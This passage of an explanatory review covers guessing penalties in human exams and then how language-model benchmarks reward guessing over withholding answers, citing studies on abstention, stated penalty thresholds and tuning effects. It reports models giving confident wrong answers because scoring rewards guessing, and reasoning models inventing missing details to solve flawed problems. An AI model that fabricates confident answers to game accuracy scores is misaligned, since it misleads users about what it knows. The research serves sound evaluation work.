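Formula scoring uses the number of answer options, so it doesn't apply to short-answer tests. The threshold rule still applies because it depends only on the chance that an answer is right.

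### Do people leave only blind guesses blank?

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, looked for a better justification of formula scoring than its inventors had given. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) called the idea that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". He replaced it with an assumption about which questions people leave blank. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, a 1988 dissertation, gives the version Lord published in 1975, which says that under formula scoring, people omit only the questions on which they would otherwise guess completely at random.

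If the premise holds, formula scoring measures ability more precisely than counting right answers does. Under formula scoring, a blind guess either gains one point or loses a third of a point, and averages zero. Leaving the question blank always scores zero, so it keeps the same average and removes the variation due to luck.

Researchers can test the premise by making people answer the questions they left blank. If these answers are blind guesses, about one in four should be right on a four-option test. Frary summarizes early results that conflict. Cross and Frary found in 1977 that people did better than chance on the questions they had omitted, and that the points they gained by answering were related to their personality. Rowley and Traub reported in the same year that people could beat chance even on questions they believed they knew nothing about. Angoff and Schrader compared large equivalent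 groups in 1984 and found no reason to think that people would answer omitted questions better than chance. Two years later, Albanese reanalyzed their data and estimated that people did beat chance in one phase of the study.

*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2012) provides a clearer test, because each person answered the same questions with and without the option to skip. Baldiga gave 406 people at a Harvard laboratory 20 history questions from practice tests for the SAT subject exams, each with four options. At first they could skip any question, and 304 of them lost a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, while the other 102 lost nothing. Later in the session, everyone had to answer all 20 questions and state how likely each answer was to be right.

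In the forced round, people in the penalty group got 39.1% of their skipped questions right, close to the 40% in the 1,000-question example. Each of these answers would have gained 0.24 points on average under Baldiga's rule and about 0.19 under full formula scoring, which deducts a third of a point for a wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, each would have lost about 0.22 points on average.

Lord's premise therefore failed for these people, but their decisions weren't a strict test of formula scoring. With a quarter-point penalty, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance, so it gained a little on average, and anyone trying to maximize their expected score should have answered everything. People still skipped questions, and their average stated chance of being right on those was between 54% and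 62%, depending on the group.

### Knowledge and attitude to risk

Without a penalty, all but one of Baldiga's participants answered every question. With the penalty, women skipped 2.84 questions on average and men 1.57. Differences in knowledge or confidence did not appear to explain this gap. Women still skipped more than men with the same number of right answers in the forced round, and women were no less confident in their answers.

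To measure attitude to risk, Baldiga offered everyone 20 gambles with the same stakes as the test questions. A gamble with a 75% chance of winning a point matched a question the person was 75% sure about. Women turned down more of the risky gambles, and people who avoided risk skipped more questions. But according to the version published in 2014, differences in attitude to risk explain less than half of the gender gap in skipping. Baldiga suggests that men and women may have different ideas of what doing well on a test means, though she can't test this with her data.

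Because some people skipped more questions than others, the test with a penalty gave different scores to people who knew the same amount. Among people who scored the same when they had to answer every question, each additional skipped question went with a score about 0.24 points lower, and women scored almost half a point lower than men on the 20-point test. In the sessions that didn't present the questions as an SAT test, women's scores rose by 1.07 points and men's by 0.40 when Baldiga required an answer to every question. Seeing the questions a second time doesn't explain the improvement, since scores didn't rise in the groups that had faced no penalty.

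The way Baldiga introduced the test also changed how often people guessed. When she described it as SAT material and converted the results to the 800-point scale, people skipped an average of 1.62 questions, down from 2.87 under the same penalty. Baldiga thinks the description may have reminded people of the usual advice to guess after eliminating an option.

Evidence from real exams is less consistent. After Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam, the large gap between men and women in skipped questions shrank. Score gaps narrowed too, mainly among the strongest students and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 mathematics tests on which half of the questions gave a point for a blank and half did not. Girls left more questions blank than boys when blanks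 earned a point, and this hurt their scores. Atwater and Saygin (2020) found that women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative tracks of the Turkish college admissions test, so the pattern may depend on the subject.

In other exams, people's attitude to risk changed what they answered but had little effect on their scores. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports an experiment with more than 500 students on a microeconomics course at a Spanish university. The researchers randomly varied which exam questions carried a penalty. Women did better than men on both parts of the exam, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Akyol, Key and Krishna found that women and high-ability test-takers avoided risk more, but judged the effect on scores small enough to support penalties.

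These results are consistent with the arithmetic. The number of points people lose by skipping depends on the penalty and on how much they know about the questions they skip. Under formula scoring, if their answers would have been nearly blind guesses, they lose almost nothing on average, and even a large difference in caution will barely affect the scores. If they skip questions on which they have useful partial knowledge, as Baldiga's participants did, the average loss grows with each question skipped.

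### Arguments over penalties

The main argument for penalizing wrong answers is that it reduces the effect of luck. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about their research, explains that guessing adds noise to exam scores and makes them a worse guide to ability. Luck matters less on longer tests. If someone guesses blindly on 6 of 20 four-option questions, luck typically moves their accuracy by about five percentage points in either direction. If they guess on 300 of 1,000, the same share of the test, it moves their accuracy by less than one point. Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, found that the loss from dropping formula scoring is usually small when measured as a correlation. The loss can look larger when expressed as the number of extra questions needed to make up for it.

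Frary concludes that most classroom tests and professional licensing exams shouldn't use formula scoring, because few test takers know nothing at all about many of the questions. He sees a better case for it on tests that hardly anyone has time to finish, where people would otherwise fill in the last answers at random. It might also suit very difficult tests with a low pass mark. Even there, he would want evidence that the scores improve, and he warns that a lucky guesser who ignores the instructions can still get an unrealistically high score.

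The main argument against penalties is that they make scores depend on people's attitude to risk and how well they understand the rule. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, accept that under formula scoring, a rational person who wants the highest expected score does at least as well by answering as by omitting. But people may have other goals or misjudge their own uncertainty, and instructions that suit all of them are very hard to write. Budescu and Bar-Hillel therefore recommend counting right answers, which discourages blanks and reduces the effect of these differences on scores. Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of ability and risk. In their model, any penalty lowers test-takers' scores more than it should, especially for those who avoid risk.

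Some examiners give credit for partial knowledge through elimination testing, in which students cross out the options they believe are wrong instead of choosing one answer. A student who can reject two of four options can show this without guessing between the other two. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compares this method with penalties for errors and reports that the share of students who left at least one question blank was on average 28.3% lower with elimination testing.

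On a long test, encouraging everyone to answer, including weaker candidates, also gives a better estimate of ability, according to research described by the Paris School of Economics. Luck averages out over many questions, and people's answers to questions they would have skipped still give information about what they know.

Language model benchmarks often have thousands of questions, so luck mostly averages out, but differences in willingness to answer don't. In the 1,000-question example, when the model stops withholding answers, a tester who counts right answers would see a gain of 120 points, and one who also subtracts a point per error would see a loss of 60, though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. A penalty can therefore make reckless guessing lower the score, which is useful if errors do serious harm, but a tester can't tell from the penalized score alone whether tuning added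 knowledge. The score would stay the same only with a penalty of two-thirds of a point per error, and the tester could work out that figure only after learning how often the model was right on the questions it had previously declined to answer.

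## Evidence that language models gain by guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because tests reward guessing. They open with an example from November 2025, when ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek were asked what PGGB stands for and gave three different wrong answers. OpenAI first presented the argument in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The argument combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that guessing raises accuracy, which follows from arithmetic. The second is that models' guesses are right often enough to change results, which researchers can check by making models answer. The third is that training and selection on accuracy have taught models to guess, and the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

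### Which tests reward guessing

The arithmetic applies to any test that gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so its importance depends on how many tests do this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards that combine existing tests. The others were SWE-bench, which asks models to fix faults in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. On SWE-bench, for example, a model that reports it can't find a fix scores the same as one that submits a faulty fix.

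The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues predicted these scores from the wording of the grading instructions and did not measure them.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this doesn't measure guessing either. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would score perfectly on this measure, even though all its answers were guesses.

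The leaderboards date from mid-2025, and some developers have since added other measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Better models won't remove the incentive to guess on ordinary tests, because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

### One model, with and without an instruction to guess

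OpenAI illustrated the argument with the SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. These results can't establish OpenAI's conclusion that guessing when uncertain improves accuracy, because the two models differ in factual recall as well as in how readily they answer. Either difference could account for o4-mini's two-point lead in accuracy.

The *Nature* paper has a better comparison, in which Kalai and colleagues reran both models on SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction never to withhold an answer.

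| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| New run, question alone | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| New run, instruction to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 points without any change to its weights. Over 4,326 questions, the model gave about 250 more right answers and 2,400 more wrong ones. With the question alone, o4-mini led by 4.6 points, but GPT-5-mini led by 1.6 once both models answered nearly everything. So o4-mini's earlier lead seems to have come from its readiness to answer rather than from greater knowledge.

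### How often the guesses are right

Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's additional answers on SimpleQA were right, and a penalty of roughly a tenth of a point per error would have canceled the gain. But the model would otherwise have left so many questions unanswered that the additional correct answers were enough to reverse the ranking of the two models.

Kalai and colleagues also tested four larger models in February 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They report accuracy and net score, which are enough to calculate the shares of wrong and withheld answers to within one or two percentage points.

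| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Right with an instruction to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% |

The instruction to guess barely affected the three models that already answered nearly everything, but it raised Claude's accuracy by nine points. If Claude then answered every question, about 27% of its additional answers were right. Its gap to GPT-5 shrank from twelve points to four, so most of the original gap came from a difference in how often the two models answered. A net score would have ranked Claude above GPT-5, at 7 to 5.

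Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, collected guesses more directly. One of their prompts asked models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know an answer, and then to add their best guess. The published rates imply that on PopQA, about 36% of these guesses were right for GPT-5 mini and 31% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the harder SimpleQA Verified, the figures were about 10% and 18%. (The paper's appendix lists "GPT-5 mini" under the identifier for GPT-5.5, so it isn't certain which model this was.)

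Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, had the most extreme result. It answered only 0.2% of the PopQA questions when the prompt allowed it to say "I don't know", but got about 30% right when the prompt just asked for an answer. A tester who saw only these two figures and assumed they came from different models would conclude that one model knew almost nothing.

None of these tests offered options to choose from, so a blind guess would almost never have been right. The correct guesses came from partial information, or from answers in which the models had low confidence. Success rates can be much higher with multiple choice. Kumaran and colleagues' results imply that about 60% of GPT-4o's withheld answers on four-option questions would have been right. There is therefore good evidence that guesses matter, but the size of the effect varies with the model, the questions and the wording of the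 permission to withhold. A guess that follows "I don't know" may also differ from the answer the model would have given if it hadn't been allowed to withhold one.

### Have tests taught models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will tend to keep the ones that guess. This is plausible, but they didn't follow any model through training to see whether such selection made it guess more.

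The paper's own theory also suggests another source of guessing. It shows that pretraining leads to false statements before anyone has scored the model on a test. The proof starts from a simpler task, which is to sort a list into true statements and errors. Half of the list consists of true statements from the training data and half of random errors. A language model can do this sorting if it labels a statement true whenever it gives the statement a probability above a fixed cutoff. Kalai and colleagues show that:

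rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − (number of valid replies / number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training data at the cutoff, and pretraining tends to make it small. The fraction is also small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that can't tell a stranger's birthday from the other dates will make many sorting mistakes, so it must also produce many false birthdays. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the data contain no errors and include many examples of "I don't know".

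A pretrained model may therefore answer when it is unsure because it imitates text in which people mostly state facts. Later training could reduce this tendency, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, and accuracy scores might only weaken the pressure to correct it. To show that accuracy scores taught models to guess, a study would have to find that models declined to answer less often after training for accuracy, while their knowledge stayed the same.

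The available comparisons don't show a consistent move toward guessing. GPT-5-mini is newer than o4-mini and withholds answers far more often. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) measured four families of small open models after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at final release. Moon prompted the models to withhold an answer if they were less than 75% likely to be right.

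| Model family | Withheld after supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7% | 12% | 10% |

In the first three families, the last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Tulu 3 recipe for this stage gives "I don't know" no reward, just as accuracy scoring gives it no credit, yet the rate of withholding answers hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the claim, because Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 withheld so few answers before this stage that their rates could hardly fall. The prompt also mentioned withholding, so the models may behave differently without that reminder.

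### Writing the penalty into the prompt

A model can't take account of an error penalty that it never sees. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the prompt next to the question. Their main version uses an equivalent rule, awarding t points for withholding an answer instead of penalizing errors, and the prompt states t as the threshold for answering. When t is zero, the prompt tells the model to guess, and the test becomes ordinary forced answering.

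Their case study tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. For each SimpleQA question, a model wrote two independent answers and then judged whether they agreed. If they did, it gave the first one. Otherwise it gave no answer. With no rule in the prompt, this check lowered accuracy in all four models, by ten points for Gemini 3 Pro and three for Claude Opus 4.5. About a fifth to a third of the answers it removed had been right, depending on the model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the method.

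The table gives net scores, multiplied by 100, with and without a one-point penalty written into the prompt.

| Model | No rule stated | No rule stated, with check | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the penalty raised every model's score, and the check raised it further. But the check also helped when the tester applied the penalty without stating it, so a hidden penalty is enough to make the check worth using. The advantage of the open rubric is that the same model can answer everything on a test without a penalty and leave some questions unanswered on a test with one.

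Kalai and colleagues report that the check also improved accuracy by one or two points when the prompt stated that there was no penalty. In that condition, however, the model chose the better of its two answers and never withheld, so the gains don't show that withholding can improve accuracy.

The four models withheld more answers as the stated threshold rose from 50% to 75% and 90%. But at the two higher thresholds, where the penalties were three and nine points, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. Stating a penalty therefore reduced unwarranted guessing in these models, but they still did a good deal of it.

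### More withholding without attention to the threshold

If a model withholds more answers after a tester states a penalty, this may look like evidence that it is weighing its chances. Moon tested this on twelve models, three stages from each of the four open families, using short questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' rule with different thresholds. In half of the conditions, Moon added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

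At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised average withholding from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered withholding by 0.8 points. Without it, the same increase lowered withholding by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more often.

| Share of questions withheld | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
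|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Twelve models, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B), without the line | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B), with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

The twelve models had little room to rise above 93%, which could explain the flat response. Results from Phi-4, a larger Microsoft model, suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Phi-4 withheld only 38% of answers at the lowest threshold, and just 2.6 percentage points more when the threshold rose to 90%. Three other models with similar room to rise changed by at most 3.4 points.

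A model could also withhold 90% of its answers at every threshold because it gives nearly all of them less than a 50% chance of being right. The decisions made with the "I abstain" line were largely consistent with such estimates, but the estimates would have been too low. Moon asked each model whether its own forced answer was true, and used graded answers to convert the reply into a realistic probability. Answering whenever this probability exceeded 50% would have meant answering 46% of the questions and getting 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7%.

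Without the line, low confidence can't explain the pattern. If a model's confidence in an answer stays the same, raising the threshold can make it withhold an answer it would have given, but can't make it give one it would have withheld. Across five thresholds, models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40.1%. The stated threshold might have changed how confident the models were, or their decisions might have been noisy, but in either case they weren't applying the threshold to a settled judgment.

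Moon then told each model how likely its own answer was to be right, so that it didn't have to judge its confidence, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated chance is 80%, for example, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 75% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the twelve models averaged 0.037. Phi-4 scored 0.31 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but on ordinary questions even these two hardly changed how often they withheld answers as the threshold rose.

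The wording of the rule affected how often the models withheld answers much more than the threshold did. At the same 75% threshold, the twelve models withheld 24% of answers when the prompt described point penalties, 35% with one paraphrase of the rule, and 10% with another. They withheld 55% when a sentence allowed "I don't know" and gave no threshold.

Training helped only partly. Moon tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 2,300 trivia questions, with examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The tuned model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered less as the threshold rose. But adding the request "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions the two versions answered at a 75% threshold from 1% and 5% to about 93%. The first version's accuracy did not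 fall when it was forced to answer every question, so training changed when it answered without any measured loss of knowledge.

These results come from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study responded to the threshold, so larger models may follow such rules better. A tester should check this by varying the threshold, because Moon's results show that a high withholding rate at a single threshold could come entirely from a line about the reply format.

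### Paying models to withhold

Zong and colleagues used prompts alone to change how often models answered, then asked for a best guess wherever a model had withheld an answer, so that they could measure accuracy under forced answering for each prompt. In every prompt in the table, they asked GPT-5 mini for its confidence and set the score at plus one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one. One version added 0.4 points for "I don't know". Another added both that reward and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

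| Prompt | Questions answered | Accuracy | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy with best guesses included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 84.8% | 43.6% | 51.4% | 45.2% |
| Penalty and reward for withholding | 68.9% | 40.1% | 58.2% | 44.6% |
| Penalty, reward and principles | 56.4% | 36.4% | 64.5% | 45.0% |

Accuracy fell by seven points and accuracy on answered questions rose by thirteen, while accuracy with the guesses included stayed at about 45%. (The accuracy figures follow from the paper's published rates.) The prompts changed which answers the model gave but had almost no effect on how many it could get right. If these rows were three stages of training, the free-answering scores would make it look as if the model was losing knowledge, and the forced scores would show that it was not.

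The answers that the model withheld were mostly wrong. With the full prompt, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. Of the questions it answered under the penalty alone but not with the reward, it would have got only about 22% right, assuming its answers were otherwise unchanged.

GPT-5 mini responded much more to the presence of a reward for withholding an answer than to the reward's size. It withheld 15% of its answers with no reward and 31% with a reward of 0.2 points. Raising the reward to 0.8 points increased this to only 35%, although the chance of being right needed to justify answering rose from 60% to 90%. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 left the share of questions answered at about 69%. When the prompt offered 40 points for "I don't know" and one point for a right answer, the model still answered roughly 43% of the questions, even though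 "I don't know" would always have scored higher.

Even with the full prompt, the model earned only about 0.34 points per question under the stated scoring rule, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by saying "I don't know" every time.

### What a penalized score says about guessing

A penalized score shows whether a model gained or lost points overall by giving the answers it chose to give, under a particular penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points and the total is negative, the model would have scored higher by withholding every answer. A tester can conclude this without knowing how the model made its decisions.

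Models can get similarly bad scores even when they differ widely in how often they answer and how often they are right. With a three-point penalty, two of Moon's models scored almost the same, at −0.79 and −0.80 points per question. The published scores and withholding rates imply that OLMo 3, after supervised fine-tuning, got about 19% of the questions right and 33% wrong, and withheld on 48%. The final OLMo 2 model got about 51% right and 44% wrong, and withheld on only 5%.

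A penalty for wrong answers can also exaggerate the effect of making a model more or less willing to answer. In Kalai and colleagues' tests of GPT-5-mini, telling the model to guess raised accuracy by 5.8 points but lowered the net score from −5 to −55. The model had the same weights in both conditions, so neither change reflected a difference in knowledge.

When the prompt states the penalty, a change in the penalized score has another possible cause, which is how the model responds to the instruction. If tuning makes a model react differently to a phrase such as "I abstain", its score can change even though its knowledge and confidence have not. A hidden penalty measures the model's default behavior, which is closer to ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

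To separate these causes, a tester needs the rates of right, wrong and withheld answers before and after tuning, and each model's forced answers to the questions it declined to answer. Testing with two or more stated thresholds would also show whether the model responds to the size of the penalty for an error or only to the mention of withholding.

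## What tuning changes besides knowledge

A change in the rates of right, wrong and withheld answers after tuning can have several sources. Tuning can change at least four things that affect a score:

- knowledge, meaning the facts and methods that lead a model to the right answer
- willingness to answer when unsure
- skill with the answer format, meaning how reliably a model puts its answer into the form that the tester reads
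- the quality of guesses, meaning how often a model is right when it answers despite being unsure

More knowledge can improve a model's guesses, but a model can also learn to guess better with the same partial knowledge, for example by ruling out options before it chooses.

The base model in the earlier example gets 50 of 100 four-option questions right and 10 wrong, and doesn't answer the other 40, where it could only guess blindly. The table shows what happens when tuning changes only one thing.

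| Hypothetical effect of tuning | Accuracy, free answering | Withholding rate, free answering | Accuracy, forced answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Learns ten answers that it used to withhold | 60% | 30% | about 68% |
| Answers every question | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Words five right answers more clearly, which the script had misread as wrong | 55% | 40% | 65% |
| Can rule out two wrong options on each of the 40 questions, but still withholds | 50% | 40% | 70% |

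Of the four changes, only greater willingness to answer leaves the forced score at 60%, provided the format makes the base model answer. If the tester merely asks for an answer and the base model still declines, greater willingness will raise the forced score too. The tester also can't tell from the forced score which of the other three changes produced a gain.

### Willingness without a change in knowledge

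The "incapable" and "capable" models of Wu and colleagues are the clearest evidence that willingness can change on its own. Wu and colleagues started from the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy, which holds that people's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react to events, what they notice and whether they try. If this also applied to language models, training a model only on the reactions of someone who feels incapable should make it give up more easily on unrelated tasks.

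To make the training data, the researchers adapted 173 everyday situations from clinical cases and combined them with questions such as "What went through your mind?", producing 343 prompts. GPT-4o then wrote short first-person replies to each prompt, expressing each of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. The six training sets had the same prompts and differed only in the replies. They contained almost nothing about answering factual questions. Three of the 173 situations involved knowing something or being tested, and "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies.

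For the factual test, the researchers used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They first recorded which option each model preferred, then added "I don't know" as an option and measured its share of the probability. They did this for five pairs of "incapable" and "capable" adapters. Three pairs came from separate training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, and one each came from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

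The "I don't know" columns below cover only the questions that both versions had answered correctly without that option.

| Model | "I don't know", incapable | "I don't know", capable | Right without the option, incapable | Right without the option, capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | 9.8% | 3.1% | 54.5% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | 12.9% | 3.7% | 53.9% | 53.2% |
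| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 62.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 63.4% | 65.2% |

In every pair, the two versions got mostly the same questions right, with an overlap of roughly nine in ten. In the first Llama run, for example, the "incapable" version got about 445 questions right and the "capable" version about 427, with 389 in common. This overlap suggests that the two versions had mostly the same knowledge, which equal totals alone would not show.

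Wu and colleagues predicted that the incapable–capable pair of beliefs would show the largest effect, and it did. Over all 817 questions, the gap in the probability of "I don't know" in Llama and Qwen was at least 6.8 points for this pair and at most 3.2 points for the other two. In Gemma, the gap was 11.9 points for incapable–capable and 7.4 and 6.2 points for the other pairs, so much of the effect in that model seems to come from negative beliefs in general.

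The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence on a nine-point scale. The "incapable" versions gave ratings 0.7 to 2.3 points lower than the "capable" ones. The "worthless" versions gave ratings 1.4 to 2.5 points lower than the "worthy" ones, but these two differed much less in how often they preferred "I don't know" than the "incapable" and "capable" versions did. Lower stated confidence therefore can't fully explain why the "incapable" versions preferred "I don't know" more often. Their training may also have raised the confidence they needed before answering, although a self-rating is only a rough measure of confidence.

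Describing the belief in the prompt, with no training, also raised the probability of "I don't know" in three of the four models tested this way. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the prompts added about two points at most, while training added almost sixteen. A prompt can't remove facts from a model's weights, so in the other three models the same kind of shift can occur without any loss of stored knowledge.

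Wu and colleagues give no rate for the base model on this test, so training on "incapable" replies may have made the model withhold more, training on "capable" replies may have made it withhold less, or both. The measure is also an average probability, not a count of withheld answers. An average of 10% could mean that "I don't know" was almost certain on a tenth of the questions, or that it had a 10% chance on all of them and was never the top choice. If the tester took the most probable option as the answer, accuracy would fall in the first case and stay the same in the second.

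The evidence that the two versions have equal knowledge is also imperfect. On 200 other factual questions, the "incapable" version of Qwen3-8B scored four points lower than the "capable" version, and Qwen had the largest gap in withholding. The difference in Llama and Gemma was 1.5 points or less. Four points is only eight questions, so it could be chance, but the case that tuning changed only willingness is stronger for Llama and Gemma.

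### Training that makes models answer more

Tuning can also make models more likely to answer. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger and more heavily tuned models avoided fewer questions than early ones and gave more wrong answers. Many of the models differed in size as well as tuning, so the overall trend doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before giving a final answer, with the models they were built from. s1.1 started as Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, and a version of DeepSeek R1 started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Both starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison concerns only the reasoning training.

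The benchmark combines 20 datasets in which some questions have no proper answer. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. The researchers also made new unanswerable questions by deleting the background from math and science problems. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model refrained from giving a definite answer. A small language model graded the responses and was correct on 88% of a sample that people had checked.

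Reasoning training lowered the rate at which models withheld answers to these unanswerable questions by 24% on average. The rate also fell in math and science, the subjects that reasoning training covers most heavily. On the answerable questions in those subjects, s1.1 was more accurate than its base model. Reasoning training therefore changed both accuracy and willingness to answer, whereas only willingness seems to have changed in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

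Fewer withheld answers could mean that the tuned models were readier to answer, or that they were worse at noticing missing information. There is some evidence for both. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, which suggests that they had noticed a problem. In other cases, they invented the missing details and solved the invented problem. A system prompt that described when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models withhold answers more often, so at least part of the behavior depended on what the prompt permitted. But Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty.

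The reasoning models also wrote up to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning before the tester's software started their final answer, while their base models replied directly. When the researchers varied the reasoning limit for s1.1 between 512 and 4,096 tokens, more reasoning made it more accurate, but withholding did not improve on one set of unanswerable math problems and fell on another. The weights were the same at every limit, so some of the 24% may come from reasoning at length during the test rather than from tuning.

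Kirichenko and colleagues also followed the Tulu 3 models through each stage of tuning, starting from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training made the models withhold answers more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, but supervised fine-tuning made them withhold far less often on questions with missing background. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced how often they withheld answers.

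In Moon's tests, by contrast, Tulu 3's withholding rate hardly changed in that last stage. The two studies used different questions. Moon's had known answers, so a model should withhold only if it isn't sure of the fact. Many AbstentionBench questions have no answer to recall, so a model should withhold however much it knows. Training can change how often a model withholds on one kind of question without changing how often it does so on the other, so a base model's withholding rate on flawed questions is a poor substitute for its rate on an ordinary knowledge test. The direction of the change also varies between models, since preference training made OLMo 3 withhold much more often in Moon's study.

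### Training that makes models withhold more

Developers can also teach withholding directly by tuning a model on examples where the right reply is to decline to answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, tested what else this training does. They wrote 1,721 questions about 598 short, silent video clips and sorted them by whether the clip showed the answer, gave partial clues or showed nothing relevant. One clip with partial clues showed only the neck of a musical instrument, with strings under the player's fingers, so the instrument could be a guitar, a bass or a ukulele.

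The main prompt allowed a direct answer, a guess that clearly expressed uncertainty, or a statement that the video didn't settle the question. The researchers tuned two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open video model, on 546 other questions. Both copies learned to answer when the clip showed the answer and to withhold an answer when it showed nothing relevant. Their training differed only in the target replies for the 147 questions with partial clues. The "refusal-aware" copy learned to withhold an answer on these, while the "guess-aware" copy learned to reply in the form "Probably X, because C", where C was the clue.

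| Type of question and reply | Base model | Refusal-aware | Guess-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visible: right answer | 90.3% | 79.9% | 84.4% |
| Answer visible: withheld | 2.7% | 15.7% | 2.1% |
| Partial clues: withheld | 50.3% | 91.6% | 30.8% |
| Partial clues: suitable guess | 1.4% | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| No relevant evidence: withheld | 86.7% | 99.2% | 87.3% |

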